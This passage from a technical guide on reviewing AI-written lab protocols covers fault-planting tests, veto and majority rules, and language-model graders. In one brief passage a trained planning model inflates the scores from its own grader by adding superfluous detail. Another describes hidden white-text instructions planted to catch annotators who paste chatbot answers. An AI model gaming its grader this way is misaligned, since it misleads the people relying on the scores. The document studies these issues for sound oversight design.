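One objection to these calculations is that experts often disagree about style. Jiang and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement among their three scientists (a Kendall's W of 0.495) to the inherent subjectivity of ranking protocols by quality. That W corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.24 between two scientists' rankings. Their explanation is plausible, and where it is right, neither scientist has made an error, so the minimum error rate doesn't apply.

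A laboratory can tell whether a plan was rejected for its style or for a fault by asking reviewers for their reasons. If reviewers gave only a preference as the reason for eight of the 12 disputed rejections in the 100-plan example, the minimum average error rate would fall from 6% to 2%. But the fact that some rejections are about style doesn't make an approval more trustworthy. A reviewer who rejects some plans for their style may also approve others for it, including AI-written plans that are well written but wrong.

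Reviewers with real responsibility may also be more careful than graders in a study. There is some support for this in radiology, where *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic and in a later study. The radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. The later study included mammograms that each radiologist had personally read in the clinic, so the comparison doesn't rest on different patients.

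Study conditions can also change how strict people are. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could call back as many women as they liked for further tests called back between 18.5% and 34% of cases, although the target in Australian practice is 10% for a first screening. The paper suggests that the readers knew no patient would be affected and may have expected a test set to contain more abnormalities than usual.

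People who flag more cases generally miss fewer, so the miss rate in a study like this could be lower than in everyday work. Laboratory reviewers have a reason to approve plans that study graders don't have, because their colleagues are waiting to start experiments. The animal research committees that approved nearly all of their own institutions' protocols may have felt a similar pressure. Whether responsibility makes reviewers better or only more lenient therefore needs to be measured in each laboratory. Even a conscientious reviewer may not know what can go wrong with a technique they have never used.

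Graders can agree that a plan is good without considering its hazards, which limits what any of the published agreement figures can support. A plan to extract DNA with chloroform could have every volume and temperature right and never mention a fume hood, and two graders scoring its correctness would agree that it is excellent. Jiang and colleagues had scientists rank protocols for quality, but machine safety and biological safety were part of a separate score for the instrument code. High agreement in the rankings would therefore not have shown whether the scientists notice dangers.

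A laboratory that wants protection against hazards has to ask reviewers about them directly and separately measure how often reviewers miss them. In one small study, reviewers agreed more closely about perceived risk than about quality. This gives some hope that the approach is feasible, but the study did not measure how often reviewers missed hazards.

### Measuring missed faults directly

In *Estimating false alarms and missed events from interobserver agreement*, Kaye (1980) recommended that psychologists who record behavior report false alarms and missed events, because these are more useful than agreement coefficients. For experimental plans, the most practical way to measure both is to put known faults into sound plans.

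*Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three articles that had been accepted for publication. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* then read each article. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, missing around 70%. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

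A reviewer can miss most errors and still reject most articles if each article contains several. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each error would find at least one in 96% of articles with nine errors, but in only 30% of articles with one. Researchers who want a realistic miss rate should therefore put one error in each test plan, or as many as faulty plans usually contain.

Experts also often fail to find and correct errors in laboratory protocols, even when told that the experiment failed. For a test in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used, then wrote three questions about each. Every question introduced a realistic error and described the resulting failure. Twelve other experts with PhDs tried to identify and correct the errors, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

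The experts' low scores don't show how often reviewers miss errors. The experts had to name a particular cause, while a reviewer might reject the plan for another good reason. But the experts also knew that something had gone wrong, which a reviewer would not know. Recognizing the errors also took practical experience that rarely appears in print, which makes the low scores less surprising and more worrying for anyone reviewing an unfamiliar technique.

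The choice of faults matters as much as the number. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems in biology, had experts alter protocols so that each change would cause an unambiguous negative result. This avoids arguments about whether an altered plan is faulty, but it excludes faults that ruin only some experiments. Li and colleagues' test set was designed for AI systems but would also suit human reviewers. It has 500 protocols for each of four kinds of defect and records where each defect is and how to correct it. Testing reviewers on even a small selection would show whether those who reliably notice a wrong temperature also notice a deleted step.

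A useful test for a single laboratory could work like this:

1. Someone who doesn't review plans takes sound plans of the usual kind and adds one fault to each, including some hazards.
2. A specialist confirms that each fault ought to stop the plan.
3. The laboratory mixes these plans with unaltered ones and sends them to reviewers among the ordinary submissions. Reviewers know that tests happen but not which plans are tests.
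4. Someone else blocks every test plan from reaching the bench or the robot, whatever the verdict.
5. The laboratory counts approved faulty plans and rejected sound plans, separately for each reviewer and kind of fault.

A test of a reviewer needs sound plans as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. A small sample also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a reviewer approves four of 40 faulty plans, her miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 23%. If she approves none of 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The miss rate depends much less than kappa does on how common faults are in the test, although a reviewer who starts to expect faults may read more closely.

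The other direct source of evidence is the results of carrying plans out. Real experiments avoid the problem that planted faults may be unlike natural ones. But most laboratories run only approved plans, so their results show how many approved plans fail, not how many faulty plans the reviewer stops. About 4.5% of the plans a lenient reviewer approves are faulty, but a reviewer who approved everything would have the same record in a laboratory where 4.5% of all plans were faulty.

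Running a sample of the rejected plans that are harmless to run would distinguish the lenient reviewer from the one who approves everything, since the latter has no rejected plans to run. In 100 submissions, the lenient reviewer approves four of the ten faulty plans and rejects the other six, so her miss rate is 40%.

Experimental results also need interpretation, since a sound plan can fail because of bad luck or poor technique. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, ProtoPilot's plan for assembling DNA failed at two stages. The system revised the plan, and later attempts produced the right sequence, which suggests that the original plan was at fault. Running both plans side by side would give stronger evidence, because it would show whether the improvement came from the revision or from better luck or technique.

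BioMARS 2.0 keeps records that link source evidence to protocols, culture conditions to measurements, and candidate drugs to experimental results. A laboratory with similar records could add each reviewer's verdict and reasons, then compare them with the outcomes as experiments finish. To test whether reviewers catch hazards, it would still have to plant faults in plans, since nobody should run a dangerous plan to check a reviewer's approval.

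## Setting an approval rule with more than one reviewer

A laboratory with more than one reviewer needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Three reviewers who each miss 40% of faulty plans can together miss 6% if one objection is enough to stop a plan, or 35% if a majority has to object.

### Vetoes and votes

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faulty plans and rejects 5% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If any of $k$ reviewers can veto a plan, a faulty plan goes ahead only when all of them miss the fault, and a sound plan goes ahead only when all of them approve it:

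$$\text{miss rate} = m^k \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1-(1-f)^k$$

If a majority of three decides, a faulty plan goes ahead when at least two reviewers miss the fault:

$$m^3 + 3m^2(1-m) = 0.064 + 0.288 \approx 0.35$$

The table applies these rules to 100 plans, ten of them faulty.

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Faulty plans approved | Sound plans held up | Chance of a fault after approval |
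|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Two, each with a veto | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.9% |
| Three, each with a veto | 6% | 14% | 0.6 | 12.8 | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.8% |

When any reviewer can veto a plan, each added reviewer stops fewer additional faulty plans than the one before. Adding a second reviewer stops 2.4 more faulty plans and delays about four more sound ones. Adding a third delays about another four sound plans but stops only one more faulty plan.

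Majority approval takes as much reading time as letting any of three reviewers veto a plan, but it stops only 0.5 more faulty plans per hundred than a single reviewer. Its main advantage is that it almost never holds up a sound plan.

The worst rule is to approve a plan if either of two reviewers approves it, which raises the miss rate to 64%. Few laboratories would choose this rule, but a laboratory adopts it by default if it lets authors take a rejected plan to a second reviewer.

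### Why majorities suit comparisons

A majority vote beats a single reviewer only on faults that more than half of reviewers would notice.

| Chance that one reviewer notices the fault | Majority of three catches it | Any of three catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 10% | 3% | 27% |

Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment with planted errors found about 30% of the major ones. At that rate, a majority vote of three reviewers would find fewer errors than one reviewer alone. If only one microbiologist in ten knows that a particular strain has no resistance to ampicillin, the other two reviewers will nearly always outvote the one who knows.

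Comparing AI systems is different because the goal is to detect the gap between them. Suppose 20% of one system's plans and 10% of another's are faulty. With the error rates above, a majority vote of three reviewers needs about 40% fewer plans than a single reviewer to distinguish the systems equally reliably, and about a quarter fewer than a rule that gives each of the three a veto. The majority vote misses a third of the faults, but it misses the same share for both systems and adds very few false alarms that would obscure the difference.

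In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write better research plans, then had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with those it wrote before training. Three experts judged the pair of plans for each of 100 research goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons.

All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of those. If each expert had preferred the trained model's plan with 70% probability, regardless of the goal, about 37 goals would have been unanimous. Ties may have lowered the actual count a little. Still, the study is good evidence that training improved the plans on average, but weak evidence about which plan was better for any particular goal.

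### Shared blind spots and complementary expertise

Extra reviewers help less when reviewers tend to miss the same faults. The middle column below uses the earlier example, in which each reviewer catches 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones. In every column, a single reviewer misses 40% of the faults.

| Rule | Independent mistakes | Some faults are hard for everyone | Identical blind spots |
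|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Two, each with a veto | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Three, each with a veto | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 41% | 40% |

When some faults are hard for everyone, the majority does slightly worse than one reviewer.

A laboratory can do better than the first column by picking reviewers with different strengths. Suppose a microbiologist catches 90% of the biological faults and 30% of the faults in how a plan uses the robot, while the robot's operator does the reverse. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, each reviewer misses 40% overall. But both miss the same fault only 7% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.7$), so together they catch almost as many faults as three reviewers who each miss 40% independently.

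Pairing specialists from different fields works only if either one can reject a plan alone. Each is usually the only one to notice the faults in her own field, and if both had to object, a fault that only one of them noticed would not stop the plan.

A laboratory therefore needs to know which faults the first reviewer misses before it chooses a second. The planted-fault test described earlier can show this, and self-assessment can help too. Goel and colleagues had their experts rate their confidence for each goal from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning that they were very familiar with related work and had checked the details. A laboratory could ask reviewers for the same rating on each technique in a plan, and find another reviewer for any technique that nobody rates at least 4.

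### Double reading and relaxed reviewers

Medicine has long used second readers. In many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. With the asbestos workers' X-rays from the previous section, each of the three radiologists alone missed an estimated 24% to 36% of the men with thickening around the lungs. A rule that flagged a man if any of the three saw thickening would have missed about 2% of these men, and a rule that required at least two to see it would have missed about 19%.

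The drawback of flagging every man whom anyone was worried about is that about half of them were probably healthy. The 2% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that mistakes are independent.

Second readers could also backfire. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same plan may read it less carefully, and the colleague may do the same. None of the studies in this reference measured this for experimental plans, but it's easy to calculate how bad it would have to be. Two vetoes are better than one careful reviewer as long as

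$$m_{\text{relaxed}}^2 < 0.40$$

so each reviewer's miss rate would have to rise from 40% to 63% before the second reviewer became useless. A smaller lapse still matters. If both miss 50%, the pair misses 25% instead of 16%.

A laboratory can test for this by planting faults and randomly telling each reviewer either that they are the only one or that there is a second. The test has to be fairly large, because even with 100 planted faults in each group, the margin of error on the difference in miss rates is about 14 percentage points.

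Reviewers should also reach their first verdicts independently. Sending the second reviewer only the plans that the first has approved would save about ten readings per hundred here, but she would then know that a colleague had found nothing wrong with them. When the stakes are high, the saving probably doesn't justify this.

Chatbots are a newer threat to reviewers' independence. In a pilot for their study, Goel and colleagues caught one of the annotators using a language model to do the grading. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, including one to use the phrase "light-weight to create", so that they could detect answers pasted from a model. If two reviewers ask the same chatbot about a plan, their verdicts may effectively be a single opinion. Reviewers should record an unaided verdict before using AI, though banning it altogether seems excessive.

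### Settling a split verdict

If two reviewers have the error rates above and make mistakes independently, they would disagree on 13 of the 100 plans, and about five of those would be faulty. A split verdict therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 36%, which is too high to ignore but doesn't prove that the plan is faulty.

A common solution is to have a third reviewer break the tie. If she reads the plan as the others did, this is a majority vote in two stages, and it misses the same 35% of faulty plans.

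Having someone check the specific objection works much better than using a tie-breaker, because the checker already knows where to look, while the tie-breaker has to notice the fault again. If the check confirms 95% of real faults and clears 80% of false alarms, the laboratory would miss 18% of faulty plans and hold up only 2% of sound ones. That is nearly as safe as giving each reviewer a veto, with about a fifth of the false alarms.

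In practice:

1. Each reviewer writes down a verdict and a reason, naming the step concerned, before seeing the other's.
2. They turn the objection into a question that has an answer, such as "Does this strain carry a gene for ampicillin resistance?"
3. Whoever can answer it most reliably does so, using the strain's records, a calculation or a small trial.
4. The laboratory records the answer. The plan goes ahead only if the answer removes the objection.

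Sometimes nobody can answer the question, but the author can change the plan, for example by leaving out the ampicillin, so that the answer no longer matters. If the objection turns out to be a preference, it becomes advice to the author and the plan goes ahead.

A corrected plan should go back to both reviewers, since a correction can introduce a new fault. LabCompiler, the system that Li and colleagues built to repair protocols before a robot runs them, compares each repaired version with the original to check for new faults. It records every problem, the evidence for it and the change made. It leaves scientific questions that the evidence can't settle for a person, and it gives up on a protocol after 12 rounds of revision. These would all be good practices for human reviewers too.

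If one of two reviewers objects to a plan, averaging their scores would hide the objection and leave it unresolved. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* partly guards against this in SCOPE, its benchmark of machine-learning experiment plans. SCOPE scores six parts of each plan from 0 to 5, and a part with a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, gets a zero.

A plan with a fatal flaw can still score 25 out of 30 because the other five parts count. This may be fine for ranking AI systems, but a confirmed fatal flaw should block approval whatever the total score.

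### Language models as extra reviewers

A language model can read every plan for very little money, and it doesn't get tired. Current models also seem to know enough to help. Li and colleagues report that on 108 multiple-choice questions about fixing laboratory protocols, GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% right and LabCompiler 86%, compared with 79% for people. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the models are clearly in the same range as people.

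The version of LabCompiler that had learned from earlier repairs was tested on protocols with planted errors. It correctly identified the type of error in 94% of protocols with a deleted step and 64% of those with a vague instruction. Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the test did not measure how often the system would flag a sound plan.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence about false alarms. Three models from 2025 and a panel of human experts judged whether machine-learning research plans met the requirements in a rubric. The models agreed with the majority of experts 89–98% of the time when that majority said a plan failed a requirement, but only 22–49% of the time when it said the plan met the requirement.

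If the experts were right, the models missed 2–11% of unmet requirements and wrongly objected to 51–78% of met ones. At those rates, a sound plan with ten requirements would almost never get through without an objection. The experts were probably too generous, since the researchers noticed that they tended to pass requirements a plan had addressed imperfectly. Some of the models' objections may therefore have been correct, but giving these models a veto would still have stopped nearly every plan.

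The models also disagreed with each other about which plans had problems. Kappa between pairs of models was only 0.20–0.34 on whether a plan had overlooked an important flaw, across plans from machine learning, medicine and other fields. It was 0.57–0.63 on whether the plan covered everything a requirement asked for. Models seem to agree more easily on whether something is present than on whether it will work, as people do.

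Taking a majority vote among the three models didn't help either. The vote matched the experts' overall preference between two plans 69% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking alone. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to prefer the vote.

### How expert disagreement limits agreement with a model

Low agreement between a model and experts isn't necessarily the model's fault. If expert scores have a reliability of $\rho$, even a grader that knew the true quality of every plan would have a correlation with those scores of only

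$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

For the short mathematical ideas discussed earlier, one expert's feasibility score had a reliability of 0.12, which limits even a perfect grader to a correlation of about 0.35 with that expert. In the reanalysis of 98 research proposals, the experts' combined feasibility ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.219, so the limit was 0.47. The models' correlations of 0.33 to 0.38 were 70–80% of that limit, which makes them less weak than they look.

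In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) had medical experts and a model grader rate the feasibility of AI-written medical hypotheses. The rank correlation between the experts' ratings and the model's was −0.08. The researchers suggest that models may reward fluent writing over scientific plausibility. That is possible, but the correlation comes from only 15 hypotheses, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.45, and the experts' own ratings may have been unreliable. The ordinary correlation for the same ratings was 0.38. The study is too small to show whether the model judged feasibility well.

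Pass-or-fail verdicts have a similar limit. When a tenth of plans are faulty, two reviewers with the error rates used in this section have a kappa of 0.29 with each other. A perfect grader would have a kappa of only 0.54 with either reviewer, because it would reject faulty plans that the reviewer approves.

A model can exceed these limits only by making the same mistakes as the experts, and a laboratory does not want that from an extra reviewer. A model that approved and rejected exactly the same plans as the human reviewer would have a kappa of 1 but would not catch any bad plans the human had missed.

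The SCOPE researchers tuned a model to match an expert. Their final kappas ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, with two of the six just below the target of 0.75, but *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* describes no further test on new plans. If the expert had a blind spot, the tuning may also have passed it on to the model.

Similar averages are even less informative about errors on single plans. Li and colleagues found that experts' and model graders' averages differed by up to about two points. On their scale for repaired protocols, giving one repair in a hundred full marks instead of zero raises the average by one point. A two-point gap could therefore come from two such errors, or from 40 errors of that size, with 21 scores too high and 19 too low. The figures support using model graders to compare systems, but not to approve single plans.

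The most useful way to test a model as an extra reviewer is to count how many planted faults it finds that the laboratory's human reviewer missed, and how often it objects to sound plans.

The model that checks plans should also be different from the one that helped write them. When Goel and colleagues trained their planning model, a copy of the original model graded its plans, and the grades rose throughout training. Grades from a stronger model that played no part in the training stopped rising after about 120 steps. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Something similar could happen on a small scale whenever an AI system rewrites a plan until a model grader passes it.

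### When one reviewer is enough

One reviewer is reasonable when a missed fault would do little harm, the laboratory could easily start again, and the equipment enforces its own limits. If the plan for freezing *E. coli* fails because of the ampicillin, someone loses a day or two and picks another colony.

Enforced limits cap the damage from faults that nobody notices, but they don't make missed faults less likely. LabCompiler, for example, accepts code for a device only if the code respects the device's limits and passes a simulation where one exists. This can stop a robot from overfilling a tube, but not from correctly carrying out a pointless experiment.

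More reviewers are worth having when a fault could injure someone, harm an animal, use up an irreplaceable sample or stay hidden for a long time. Even a routine step like freezing bacteria can carry these risks. If the frozen tube holds the only copy of a strain and the original plate has been thrown away, a mistake may not be discovered until years later, when it is too late to fix. The same freezing plan can therefore need two reviewers when the strain is irreplaceable and only one otherwise.

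### A worked decision

Suppose a microbiology lab has a robot that runs AI-written plans. When the lab tested its reviewers on plans with and without planted faults, they missed 16 of 40 faulty plans and rejected 5% of sound ones. About 10% of the plans the lab receives are faulty. A review takes half an hour, and answering a mistaken objection takes two hours.

Most of the plans use strains that the laboratory has plenty of, and a missed fault wastes about 15 hours of work. A few use samples from patients who can't give another. The laboratory estimates that it would lose about 200 hours if one of those samples were lost.

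If mistakes are independent, giving a second reviewer a veto is worthwhile when a missed fault costs more than

$$\frac{r + (1-\theta)f(1-f)h}{\theta m(1-m)} = \frac{0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.0475 \times 2}{0.1 \times 0.24} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

where $r$ is the time for a review, $h$ is the time lost to a mistaken objection, and $\theta$ is the share of plans that are faulty. The top line is the extra work per plan, and the bottom line is the share of plans in which the second reviewer catches a fault that the first one missed.

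The table gives the total cost per 100 plans, including reviews, mistaken objections and missed faults.

| Rule | Routine plans | Plans with patient samples |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 119 hours | 859 hours |
| Two vetoes, independent mistakes | 142 hours | 438 hours |
| Two vetoes, complementary expertise | 128 hours | 258 hours |
| Three vetoes, independent mistakes | 185 hours | 304 hours |
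| Majority of three | 204 hours | 855 hours |

The laboratory decides to use one reviewer for routine plans. For plans with patient samples, it uses a microbiologist and the robot's operator, either of whom can veto a plan. A majority of three would save little time over a single reviewer for these plans, because the extra reading would use up nearly all the time saved on mistaken objections and missed faults.

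The test of 40 faulty plans leaves the miss rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%, but the break-even point stays between 23 and 30 hours across that range. The share of faulty plans affects it much more. If only 2% of plans were faulty, the break-even point would be 124 hours. If 20% were, it would be 12 hours, and even routine plans would be worth giving a second reviewer. The laboratory should therefore keep counting faults, especially after it switches to a new AI system.

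The laboratory also considers adding a language model for routine plans. Suppose the model finds half of the faults that the reviewer misses, but also flags 30% of sound plans. If it could veto plans, the laboratory would avoid 30 hours of wasted work per 100 plans but lose about 51 hours to mistaken vetoes. If the model can only comment, and the reviewer needs six minutes to dismiss a bad comment, the loss falls to about three hours. The laboratory lets the model comment after the reviewer has recorded her own verdict.

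None of these calculations assigns a value to an injury. For plans with a serious hazard, the laboratory adds a safety reviewer who can veto the plan, and physical safeguards that work even if all the reviewers miss something.

The reviewers first disagree a few weeks later, over a plan that takes ten 10 µL portions from a patient's 100 µL sample. The microbiologist approves it, but the operator objects that the robot can't reach the last 15 µL in that kind of tube. They try it with water, and the ninth portion is only half the planned volume, with nothing left for the tenth. The author cuts each portion to 8 µL, the microbiologist confirms that this is enough for the test, and both reviewers approve the new version.
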